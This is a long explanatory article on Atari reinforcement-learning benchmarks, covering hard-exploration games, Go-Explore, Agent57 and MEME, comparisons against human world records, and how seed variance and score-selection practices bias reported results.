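Between 2015 and 2018, the best median score on the Atari games rose more than fivefold, but the agents that achieved those medians made little progress on five games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Skiing. By 2021, two new programs, Go-Explore and Agent57, had reached human level on all five, although researchers disagreed about whether Go-Explore had done so fairly.

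### Rewards that random play almost never finds

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The explorer starts on a ledge near the top of the first room and earns no points until he reaches a key hanging on the left, which is worth 100. To get there, he climbs down a ladder, jumps to a rope, jumps from the rope to a ledge on the right, and climbs down a second ladder to the floor. He then runs left, jumps over a rolling skull, climbs a third ladder, and jumps for the key. He loses a life if he touches the skull or falls too far.

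An agent that learns only from points has nothing to learn from until it reaches the key and scores for the first time. If every reward so far has been zero, DQN's estimates settle near zero for every action and give no basis for choosing the ladder over a fatal fall. The agent can reach the key only by chance. Suppose the room has seven obstacles and random play gets past each of them one time in ten (these numbers are invented). The agent would then reach the key about once in ten million attempts. A person recognises a key and a ladder and can guess what to do with them.

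Researchers call Montezuma's Revenge a hard-exploration game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues put Pitfall and Private Eye in the same group, and say an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward in these games.

Pitfall also punishes exploration. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) counts only 32 rewards in the game's 255 rooms, while many ordinary actions lose a few points. Agents learned to stand still or pace near the start, which scores zero. Because random play averages −229, doing nothing earns a human-normalised score of about 3%.

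### Rewards that come too late

Skiing poses a different problem because, according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the agent receives its reward only at the end, based on the total time. The player steers downhill through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. Scores are negative because time counts against the player. The best possible score is −3,272, the human reference is −4,337, and random play averages −17,098.

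Every finished run of Skiing produces a score, so the agent doesn't have to search for one, but it struggles to work out which of its many moves raised or lowered that score. This problem is known as credit assignment. DQN makes it harder by steeply discounting distant rewards, so an agent that misses an early gate has almost no incentive to avoid missing it next time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues identify the same problem in Solaris, a space game that combines combat with navigation.

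### How the medians rose anyway

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced a way for agents to learn more often from surprising memories, calls the mean score unreliable because Video Pinball dominates it. That was a good reason to report medians, but an agent could score zero on its 28 worst games out of 57 without changing its median.

The table shows three agents' results from human starts, as Hessel and colleagues list them. Double DQN is the tuned version. The last column gives the human reference from ordinary starts, so it is only a rough guide.

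| | DQN | Double DQN | Rainbow | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 57 games | 68% | 110% | 153% | 100% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 47 | 42 | 154 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −113 | −187 | −38 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 208 | −576 | 1,704 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 1,295 | 810 | 2,861 | 12,327 |
| Skiing | −12,142 | −11,490 | −11,686 | −4,337 |

Rainbow's median score across games was more than twice DQN's, but on Montezuma's Revenge it averaged only about as many points as an agent gets for collecting one and a half keys. All three agents lost points on Pitfall. Their Skiing scores look better as percentages because random play does so badly at the game, but they hardly differed, at roughly 40% each.

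The largest jump in the median came in March 2018. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced Ape-X, a DeepMind agent that learns from 360 copies of itself playing in parallel. It trained on 22.8 billion frames per game, or about 12 years of play, in five days. With no-op starts, the published medians were:

| Agent | Date | Median of 57 games |
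|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 79% |
| Double DQN (tuned) | September 2015 | 117% |
| Rainbow | October 2017 | 223% |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 434% |

Ecoffet and colleagues include Ape-X in a group of agents that scored 2,500 or less on Montezuma's Revenge and zero or less on Pitfall. A score of 2,500 would be about half the human reference, so Ape-X may have made real progress on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall, it failed to achieve a positive score despite over a hundred times as much training as Rainbow.

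All of this was public. Hessel and colleagues reported every game's score and charted the number of games in which each agent reached 20%, 50% or 100% of human level.

### Go-Explore's archive

By 2018, the usual remedy for sparse rewards was intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best agents of this kind averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the human reference score, but scored nothing on Pitfall.

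Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, suggested two reasons why the bonuses fell short. The first, which they called detachment, is that an agent can use up the bonuses along one route, wander off to another, and forget how to get back to where it left off. The second, derailment, is that the random moves an agent makes to discover new things can also knock it off course on the way to a promising place. In training, for example, DQN made a random move at least 10% of the time, so its chance of getting through 100 decisions without one was at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

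Go-Explore avoids both problems by remembering where it has been and going straight back there before it explores. To decide whether a place is new, it shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats all screens that look the same at that size as one "cell". It keeps an archive of these cells, each with the moves that led there, the score so far and a saved copy of the game. It then repeats four steps:

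1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to something new.
2. Load the saved game, which puts the player back in exactly that situation.
3. Make 100 random moves, usually repeating the previous one so that the player keeps going in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has found a higher-scoring or shorter route to an old cell, store that instead.

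This phase uses no neural network. It completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs, each 1.2 billion frames long. In 51 of those 57, its best route exploited a bug that lets the player collect gems in the treasure room indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded such routes from the next phase.

The result so far is a list of joystick moves that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way, so, like the Brute's memorised sequences, it would fail after a small delay. A second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, therefore trains a neural network to play well when the game varies. The network starts near the end of a recorded route and practises, with random delays, until it scores at least as well as the recording. The training program then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the process until the network can play from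 the beginning. This worked in only 40% of attempts with one recording, but in all five attempts with ten recordings.

### Results with and without knowledge of the game

The researchers also tried a version that used information specific to each game. It defined a cell by the player's position and room number, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys collected, instead of comparing shrunken screens. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presented improvements to both versions. All the scores below are averages from tests with sticky actions.

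| Version | Game-specific knowledge | Loads saved games while exploring | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, screen only | No | Yes | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019, with knowledge | Yes | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021, screen only | No | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021, with knowledge | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, policy-based | Yes | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |
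| Human reference | | | 4,753 | 6,464 |

In 2021, game-specific knowledge multiplied the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 40 and the score on Pitfall by 15. Pitfall has many rooms that look almost identical but require different actions, and an agent that knows the room number can tell them apart. The 2021 average score on Pitfall was 102,571, close to the game's maximum of 112,000.

The 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge are harder to interpret. The levels after the third are nearly identical, so an agent that can complete the third can keep going and collect more points. Ecoffet and colleagues say the 400,000-frame time limit was the main constraint on the score. Most of the gap between 43,791 and 1,731,645 therefore probably comes from the agent repeating a level it had learned rather than discovering anything new.

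Even without game-specific knowledge, the 2021 version beat the human reference on all five games that earlier agents had failed. It averaged 95,756 on Private Eye, 19,671 on Solaris and −3,660 on Skiing. It beat the Pitfall reference by only about 490 points.

### What counted as solving a game

Uber's first announcement, in November 2018, started an argument about whether these results were comparable with other agents'. One objection was that Go-Explore could return to a distant room instantly by loading a saved game, while other agents had to play their way back each time. Another was that the exploration phase ran on a game with no randomness, so it could build on a lucky sequence of moves that might never work again once randomness was added. The first announcement also tested the finished agents only with no-op starts, which are a weak check against memorisation.

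The third objection was to hand-chosen features. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues place Go-Explore among methods that use such features, knowledge of the game or special prior training "to side-step the exploration problem". One version of Go-Explore used only the screen, but Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, call its method of shrinking screens "highly specific to Atari".

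Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that there are two kinds of problem. Sometimes an agent has to learn in the real world, where nobody can reload a saved state. But developers usually train robots first in a simulator, where they can save and reload states and turn off randomness. If the finished robot works reliably, they argued, it doesn't matter that part of its training was deterministic. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem and claimed success only on the kind where an agent can train without randomness but must handle it when tested. They also added sticky actions to their tests. Only the exploration phase used game-specific knowledge, and the finished network played from the screen alone.

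Go-Explore's developers also acknowledged a weakness in the method. For example, an agent that has to cross a busy highway could either run through the traffic or take a bridge. In a simulation without randomness, it could find a perfectly timed dash between the cars and record that as the shortest route. It would then ignore the bridge, and later training could not make the dash safe.

The policy-based version in the 2021 paper avoids the first two objections. It trains a neural network to travel back to a chosen cell instead of loading a saved game, and it handles randomness throughout training. It scored much lower than the version that loads saved games, but still far above the human reference. However, Ecoffet and colleagues tested it only with game-specific knowledge, so none of their results on these two games avoids all three objections.

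In the 2021 paper, the researchers also trained networks on fewer games than its broadest claim suggests. The exploration phase found sequences of moves that beat the human reference in all 55 games they tried, but they trained networks to play reliably on only 11. For the other 44, they cited other researchers' agents that already played well. Go-Explore is strong evidence that a program can find high-scoring sequences of moves in these hard games, but weaker evidence that one method can learn to play them all.

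### How Agent57 adjusts to each game

Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in March 2020, was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It combines two earlier DeepMind agents. R2D2 added a memory of earlier screens to the DQN approach, and Never Give Up (NGU) added bonuses for novelty.

The bonus depends on how unfamiliar a situation is, both within the current episode and over the whole of training. The agent tries to maximise a total reward:

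total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The exploration rate, β, sets how much novelty counts. At zero, only points count. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. Each policy also has its own discount, γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, which sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9999, a reward thirty seconds away counts 96% as much as an immediate one, compared with about 1% at DQN's setting of 0.99. The most exploratory policies have the lowest γ, because novelty bonuses come often, and the policies that focus on points have the highest.

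NGU already had a family of policies like this, but it practised all of them equally. Agent57 adds a controller that picks one policy for each episode. The controller tracks the game points each policy has recently earned and favours the best ones, while still trying the others. On Skiing, it soon settled on a long horizon. On Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and moved towards longer horizons as the agent improved.

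A single setting for every game had not worked. With a discount of 0.9999, R2D2 averaged −4,596 on Skiing, 98% of human level, but the same discount made its training unstable on the full set of games.

Two other changes helped. Agent57 uses separate networks to estimate game rewards and novelty bonuses, so that neither dominates the other. Without this change, its capped score on ten especially hard games fell by more than 20%. It also learns from sequences of 160 decisions instead of R2D2's usual 80, which made the biggest difference on Solaris.

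### Why its designers looked at the lowest scores

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose the capped mean because they wanted a measure of generality that emphasised the games where an agent was still below human level. They also reported percentiles, including the 5th, which with 57 games falls between the third- and fourth-lowest scores.

Their summary table compares Agent57 with several other agents. "R2D2 with controller" is R2D2 with a controller that adjusts only the planning horizon.

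| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | 5th percentile | Games not above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 0.03% | 6 |
| R2D2 with controller | 5,462% | 2,358% | 96.9% | 93% | 3 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 117% | 0 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 94.3% | 50% | 5 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 95.1% | 64% | 6 |

MuZero had a higher mean and median than Agent57 but failed six games that Agent57 passed. NGU also failed six games and had the lowest averages, so high averages do not always go with more failures. Agent57 and R2D2 show most clearly how little the median reveals, because their medians are almost identical but R2D2 failed five games and Agent57 failed none.

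The scores for MuZero's six failures, normalised from the points in the same paper, include all five of the games that had held back earlier agents:

| Game | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 197% |
| Pitfall | 3% | 284% |
| Private Eye | 22% | 115% |
| Solaris | −11% | 387% |
| Skiing | −101% | 101% |
| Venture | 0% | 221% |

MuZero played Beam Rider and Asteroids extraordinarily well, and those two games account for 78% of its lead over Agent57 in mean score.

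The 5th percentile shows MuZero's failures, but it wouldn't show failures on only one or two games. Counting the games an agent fails is a simpler check, but a tiny difference in score can decide whether a game counts as a pass. Agent57 beat the human reference on Skiing by 134 points, with a listed spread of ±608. That score is an average of six training runs, taken at the best point in training, so some of the runs probably fell short of human level. On Private Eye, the margin was about 10,000 points and the spread was nearly 30,000.

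Ecoffet and colleagues objected that Agent57 was tested without sticky actions, which made its tests easier than theirs. Agent57's published settings confirm that its tests used only no-op starts.

### The cost, and how quickly it fell

Agent57 passed the human reference score on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Skiing, the last game where it did so, took 78 billion. The full training budget was 90 billion frames per game, or about 48 years of play, compared with two hours of practice for DeepMind's human tester in 2015.

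Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reported that an improved version called MEME had passed all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 200 times as many. The "200x" in their title compares the agents on the game each took longest to pass. Across all the games, the improvement ranged from 9 times on Road Runner to 721 times on Skiing, with a median of 35 times.

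MEME learns more from each frame than Agent57 did. It uses each piece of experience to train its whole family of policies, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. MEME also learns from the latest version of its own estimates instead of an older copy, so a rare reward affects its other estimates sooner. To keep this from making training unstable, it ignores some updates that would move an estimate too far.

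The averages again gave a poor picture of which agent was the most general. After 200 million frames, MEME had a lower median than two other DeepMind agents but had passed more games:

| Agent, after 200 million frames | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli | 1,077% | 52 |
| MuZero | 1,006% | 49 |
| MEME | 848% | 54 |

Kapturowski and colleagues also addressed the objection about sticky actions by training and testing MEME again with them. It still passed all 57 games, this time after 505 million frames. However, they had tuned its settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, so its success on those four is weaker evidence of generality than its success on Private Eye, which they did not use for tuning. Like DQN, MEME needs a separately trained network for each game.

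### How long the failures lasted

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in February 2015. Agent57 averaged 9,352 in March 2020. That was about twice the human reference score, but only about a quarter of the 34,900 that Ecoffet and colleagues cite for human experts. For most of those five years, median scores across games rose rapidly but did not show that agents still scored almost nothing on some games.

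Someone who looked only at the failures could have been just as wrong. The early zeros accurately measured what those agents could do, but they were a poor guide to how long the failures would last. In March 2018, when Ape-X set its record median, someone looking at the scores on Pitfall could reasonably have concluded that this kind of agent could not explore. Two years later, Agent57 averaged 18,756 on Pitfall, nearly three times the human reference. It still learned by estimating future rewards from stored experience, as DQN had, but DeepMind had added memory, novelty bonuses and an adjustable planning horizon, and had given it far more training.

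## Rainbow measured against human world records

Agent57 reached human level on all 57 games, but "human level" still meant the score of a reference player who had practiced little, about two hours per game in the 2015 test. A few months before Agent57 appeared, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) had used human world records as the baseline instead. On half the games, Rainbow, then one of the best published agents, got less than 5% of the way from random play to the record.

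### From reference player to record holder

The records came from Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game scores. In July 2019 it had records for all of the study's 61 games except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis, leaving 58. The record-normalised score uses the usual formula, with the record in place of the reference player's score.

In Space Invaders, random play scores 136, the usual reference player 1,669 and the record holder 621,535. An agent that scores 7,385 gets 473% on the usual scale and 1.2% on the record scale.

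The record holders' own median on the usual scale is about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow. Their mean is about 99,300%, but 85% of that comes from Video Pinball, where the record is 89 million and the reference player scored only 12% more than random play. (These averages cover 54 games, because four of the 58 have no score from the reference player.)

Researchers disagree about how good the reference player was. Hessel and colleagues call the 100% mark the average score of "a human expert". Toromanoff and colleagues describe the same standard as a beginner's. They credit their reference scores to the 2015 DQN paper, but for Boxing they use 12.1 instead of the tester's 4.3.

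### Rainbow re-tested

Toromanoff and colleagues first converted Rainbow's published scores to the record scale. Then they retrained Rainbow under the rules Machado and colleagues recommended, including sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions. They also trained their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, which uses a newer method to predict the range of possible future rewards. Every agent in the table learned from 200 million frames per game.

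| Agent | Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, as published | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.1% | 2 |
| Rainbow, retrained | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.9% | 0 |
| Rainbow, retrained | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.1% | 1 |
| Rainbow, retrained | None | 2.83% | 24.5% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.6% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.2% | 1 |
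| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.9% | 4 |

With the same 30-minute limit, the stricter rules cut Rainbow's median from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same rules. A reader who compares a new agent with an old one tested under different rules could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for years of progress.

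The experiment does not show which rule mattered most, because several changed at once, including how scores were reported. The retrained agent was also a new implementation of Rainbow that ranked its stored experiences slightly differently.

Training one agent on all 61 games takes about a year on a single graphics processor, so most results come from one training run per game. Toromanoff and colleagues did five runs on 14 games and found that the median over those games varied by about 0.2 points from run to run. Rainbow-IQN's lead of 0.3 points on the full set is not much bigger than this variation. The difference is much clearer on Asteroids, where all five Rainbow-IQN runs learned to survive indefinitely and none of the five Rainbow runs did.

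### Time limits and corrupted scores

In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute score for the same quality of play. Researchers had used both limits, so their results on these games cannot be compared.

Agents that all survive to the time limit also tend to get similar scores. For Atlantis, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists published 30-minute scores of 826,660 for Rainbow, 841,200 for LASER and 849,968 for IMPALA. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that such small differences can't be used to tell which method is better.

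Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the 30-minute limit, apart from a practical maximum of 100 hours, and ended an episode only after five minutes without a reward. They called these rules SABER. Without the limit, Rainbow-IQN beat the human record on four games. On three of them, Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, it was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. A 30-minute limit is unfair to the agent because, according to Toromanoff and colleagues, people took several hours to set the records, but without a limit an agent can win because it doesn't get tired.

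Fan objects that without a time limit, an agent can circle forever in some games, such as Kangaroo. The five-minute rule doesn't prevent this if each circuit earns a few points. He prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, which also rewards agents for scoring quickly.

Faults in the emulator, the program that imitates the console, also caused problems. Battle Zone regularly froze, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. One freeze could ruin a training run. In Asterix, an agent that reached a million points received a reward of minus one million, which sent its score back to zero. An agent that played almost perfectly could therefore finish with any score below a million, and a weaker agent might appear better. Toromanoff and colleagues saw signs of this in the published Asterix results for both Rainbow and Ape-X, and found the same fault in Video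 Pinball and Defender.

The fault may have affected later results too. In *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021), an agent called GDI-H³ scored 999,999 on Asterix, 978,190 on Video Pinball and 970,540 on Defender. All three scores are just below a million, while the records for Video Pinball and Defender are 89 million and 6 million. If the emulator was still resetting the score, no agent could have beaten those two records.

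### Where the agents went wrong

Toromanoff and colleagues also watched what their agents did in games where they scored badly.

In Bowling, the cause was the same limit on rewards as in DQN's training, which made a strike worth no more than a single pin. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock pins down one at a time, and it averaged about 30 points out of a possible 300. The 2015 scores were only indirect evidence for this explanation, but here the researchers saw the behaviour it predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that can tell large rewards from small ones and averaged 250 points. That result also fits the explanation, but DreamerV3 differs from Rainbow-IQN in many other ways, so its handling of rewards may not be the only reason for its higher score.

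In Bank Heist, the agent learned to spend the whole game collecting one bonus that reappeared at every change of level. The researchers saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. This kind of play can look impressive on the usual human scale. Rainbow's published Bank Heist score of 1,358 points is 182% of human level on that scale but 1.6% on the record scale. MuZero, DreamerV3 and GDI-H³ all scored between 1,000 and 1,400 after 200 million frames, so they may have been stuck in the same way. Agent57, with far more training, reached 23,072.

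River Raid requires some knowledge that people have before they start playing. The player flies a plane that is running out of fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while flying over it refuels the plane and allows a longer flight. The agent never learned to treat fuel as useful, so it shot the containers and died early.

### Which claims each reference supports

Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that general learning agents are far from the best human performance, and their scores support this. The question in their title, whether the agents are "superhuman", is harder because the answer depends on which humans they are compared with.

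A world record is an extreme standard, because record holders are specialists who may have practised one game for years, and some may have used glitches that ordinary players don't know about. Toromanoff and colleagues call a record-normalised score below 1% "failing" and one below 10% "poor". By these rules, the usual human reference player would be failing at 20 of the 54 games that have both scores and poor at another 20. That player's median is about 2.3%, slightly below the retrained Rainbow's 2.6%. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a score of 34,900 points for human experts on Montezuma's Revenge, but even that would be only 3% on this scale, because the record is 1.2 million. A low percentage is therefore not evidence that an agent plays worse than most people.

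The records are also uneven. Four of them are estimates, because Twin Galaxies reported something other than the game's score, such as the distance driven in Enduro. Seven are exactly 999,999 or 1,000,000, which suggests that the player stopped there or that the game could not display more. The record for Star Gunner is eight times the reference player's score, while the one for Kangaroo is almost 500 times. Some of this variation comes from the games, but some may reflect how many people tried to set a record.

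An agent that beats the usual reference plays better after training than one person did after a little practice, while one that beats the record plays better than anyone who has registered a score, at least if the time limits were similar. Many readers would take "human level" to mean as good as someone who plays the game regularly. Neither result shows this, and researchers would need scores from a sample of regular players to support the claim.

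### Later agents on the record scale

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping each record-normalised score at 100% and then averaging them. The table compares this average with the usual median. Every agent in it trained on 200 million frames per game. The first three played 55 games and the last two played 57. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 learn a model of each game and train inside it.

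| Player | Median, usual human scale | Capped mean, record scale |
|---|---|---|
| Usual human reference | 100% | 13% |
| DQN | 65% | 12% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 17% |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | 215% | 28% |
| MuZero | 693% | 34% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 830% | 38% |

From DQN to DreamerV3, the median rose almost thirteenfold and the capped mean about threefold. Both measures show real progress and put Rainbow ahead of the reference player. But the capped mean also shows how much room DreamerV3 still had to improve, even with a median of 830%.

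The choice of scale can also change which agent ranks higher. Hafner and colleagues compared Rainbow with IQN, the method that Rainbow-IQN borrows from. Rainbow had the higher mean and median on the usual scale, while IQN had the higher mean on the record scale, with or without the cap.

Other researchers count how many human world records an agent has broken. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported 24 for its agent after a billion frames per game, the most of any agent it compared. For three of the other agents, the table also shows how many games each one beat the usual human reference on.

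| Agent | Training frames per game | Records matched or broken | Games above the usual human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 (2020) | 90 billion | 18 | 57 |
| GDI-H³ (2021) | 200 million | 22 | 50 |
| MEME (2022) | 1 billion | 16 | 57 |

GDI-H³ broke more records than Agent57 or MEME, with much less training, yet on seven games it scored below the usual human reference, a lightly practised player. It reached 3% of human level on Pitfall, 22% on Private Eye and 53% on Montezuma's Revenge. Kapturowski and colleagues designed MEME to pass the human reference on every game, and it did, but it broke the fewest records of the three. An agent can break many records by excelling at some games, even if its weak games reduce the number on which it passes the human reference.

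Fan's count of 22 records broken by GDI-H³ includes four exact ties, on Boxing, Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command, because Fan treats equaling a record as breaking it. The count also includes Tennis and Double Dunk, for which the 2019 study found no registered record. GDI-H³ therefore beat, on 16 games, a record listed in that study.

Differences in test rules make all these counts approximate. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), a later version of the GDI paper, takes each agent's scores from the paper that introduced it, so only some agents faced sticky actions. The time limits may have differed too. Fan lists GDI-H³ with a 30-minute limit and a score of 3.8 million on Atlantis. But Toromanoff and colleagues had called another agent's published score of 2.3 million on that game almost certainly wrong, because it seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes. Either they misjudged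 how fast an agent could score or GDI-H³ played for longer.

Even when scores are measured against human world records, a few games can inflate the uncapped mean. GDI-H³'s mean is 154% on the record scale, where 100% equals the record, although Fan notes that at least 35 of the 57 records remained unbroken. About 60% of the sum behind that mean comes from five games: James Bond, Up N Down, Assault, Star Gunner and Time Pilot. On James Bond, GDI-H³ scored 620,780 against a record of 45,550, which counts as 1,364%.

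## Five algorithms retrained one hundred times

Researchers usually train an Atari agent one to five times per game and report the average score. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues measured how much that average depends on luck. They retrained five published algorithms 100 times each and found that some published comparisons reflected chance or how researchers chose which scores to report.

### How far chance moves a score

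The study used Atari 100k, a benchmark for agents that learn quickly. An agent gets 100,000 actions on each of 26 games, about two hours of play per game and one five-hundredth of the usual training. One run on one game takes three to five hours on a graphics processor, which is little computing by the standards of the field. Even so, most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs.

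All five algorithms build on Rainbow. Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) and OTRainbow (OTR) are versions of it tuned for short training. CURL and DrQ also learn from slightly altered copies of each screen, and SPR learns to predict its own internal summary of future screens.

Agarwal and colleagues had 100 runs of each algorithm, so they could simulate studies with only a few. They drew five runs at random, calculated the median score over the 26 games, put the runs back, and repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied so widely that, with five runs of each algorithm, SPR's estimated lead over DrQ could plausibly be anything from −9 to +18 percentage points. The published medians were often far from the average that repeated experiments would give.

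The table compares published medians with those from the 100 new runs. The published figures appear in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced SPR, and the new ones in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022).

| Algorithm | Runs behind the published median | Published median | Median from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 20 | 17.5% | 9.2% |
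| DrQ | 5 | 26.8% | 31.3% |
| SPR | 10 | 41.5% | 39.6% |

Luck doesn't explain all of these changes. CURL's developers had used a more generous scoring rule, described below, and DrQ's new figure seems to come from a version that makes fewer random moves.

The published medians may rank DER and OTR in the wrong order. They were 16.1% for DER and 20.4% for OTR, each from five runs, but the new runs suggest that DER is the better algorithm. However, neither algorithm had public code, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own versions, and they changed one of DER's settings to match DrQ and SPR. That change may have raised DER's scores.

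Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assumed were enough. To show why, they compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm that scored exactly 25% higher, and needed 25 runs of each to detect the difference in medians. Detecting a 10% improvement took 100 runs of each. Fixing the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm might score differently with other seeds and graphics processors add randomness of their own. When the researchers trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated.

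### Why a median of noisy averages is biased

More runs also correct a less obvious error. With few runs, a median can be too low or too high on average, even if nobody selects the results. Suppose an agent always scores 20% on game A and 60% on game B. On game C, half of its training runs score 0% and the other half score 100%.

| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
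| One run, C fails | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| One run, C succeeds | 20% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The true median is 50%, but a researcher with one run per game is equally likely to report 20% or 60%, which average to 40%. Bad luck on game C lowers the median by 30 points, but good luck raises it by only 10, because game B's score then becomes the median. With two runs per game, the average reported median is 45%, and it gets closer to 50% as runs are added, while the mean across games doesn't have this bias.

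The bias can also go the other way. If game C gave 0% or 30%, the true median would be 20%, but the median from a single run would average 25%. In the real data, SPR's median from five runs differed from its 100-run median by about 3 points on average, more than a third of its lead over the adjusted version of DrQ.

### Reporting the best of several scores

*CURL* (2020), the paper that introduced the algorithm, reported a median of 17.5% against 16.1% for DER, and higher scores than DER on 19 of the 26 games. But it reported CURL's best result from ten tests during training, while the usual practice is to report the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, its scores were far above CURL's published ones. DER was very probably also better when both were scored the usual way.

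The best of several noisy scores is biased upwards because each score is part skill and part luck, and the highest tends to be the luckiest. For example, an agent might average 100 points, with each test equally likely to give 90 or 110. A single test is right on average, but the best of ten is 110 unless all ten give 90, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Reporting the best score therefore almost always overstates the agent's average by 10 points.

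Choosing among settings has the same effect. SUNRISE's developers tried eight configurations of their algorithm on each game and reported the best result for that game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a setting that changed nothing, then taking the best result from eight identical "configurations". This alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER.

One remedy is to choose the settings with one set of runs, then train again with new seeds and report only the new scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, recommends this as a reasonable starting point. The new scores fairly represent the chosen settings, though those settings may not be the best. Researchers who want to know the best that many attempts can achieve need to repeat the whole best-of-many procedure.

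### Showing the uncertainty and the spread

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to get more from three to ten. The main one is to report a range, using a method called the stratified bootstrap. With five runs on each of 26 games, it works like this:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from its five runs, returning each score after drawing it so that it can come up again.
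2. Compute the aggregate, such as the IQM, from the resulting 130 scores.
3. Repeat both steps 50,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

"Stratified" means each game's scores are drawn separately, so every game is still included in the total. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.

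Agarwal and colleagues found the intervals accurate for medians and IQMs with about ten runs, but too narrow with three. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that bootstrap intervals could need 50 to 100 runs or more to be trustworthy. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small test problems, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They tested a different aggregate on different tasks, so their figure may not carry over to Atari.

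An interval computed from a sample of runs can't reveal a failure that never occurred in that sample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple navigation task on which about 5% of DQN's training runs fail badly. A sample of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and a researcher would then conclude that DQN is better and more consistent than it is.

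A performance profile shows the whole spread of scores. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of all runs, across all games, that scored above it:

share above threshold = number of scores above threshold / (number of games × runs per game)

Profiles show how many runs beat random play, reached half of human level, or exceeded human level. They also show why rankings change. On the full-length Atari benchmark, IQN has more runs than Rainbow above 200% of human level but fewer above lower thresholds, so which agent is better depends on which thresholds matter.

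Agarwal and colleagues recommend two aggregates alongside the profile, the IQM and the optimality gap. The IQM needs far fewer runs than the median for the same precision, and it has much less bias. For SPR, the average error from using three runs was about 5 points for the median and 0.6 for the IQM. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 100%, ignoring any surplus. It is close to 100% minus the capped mean.

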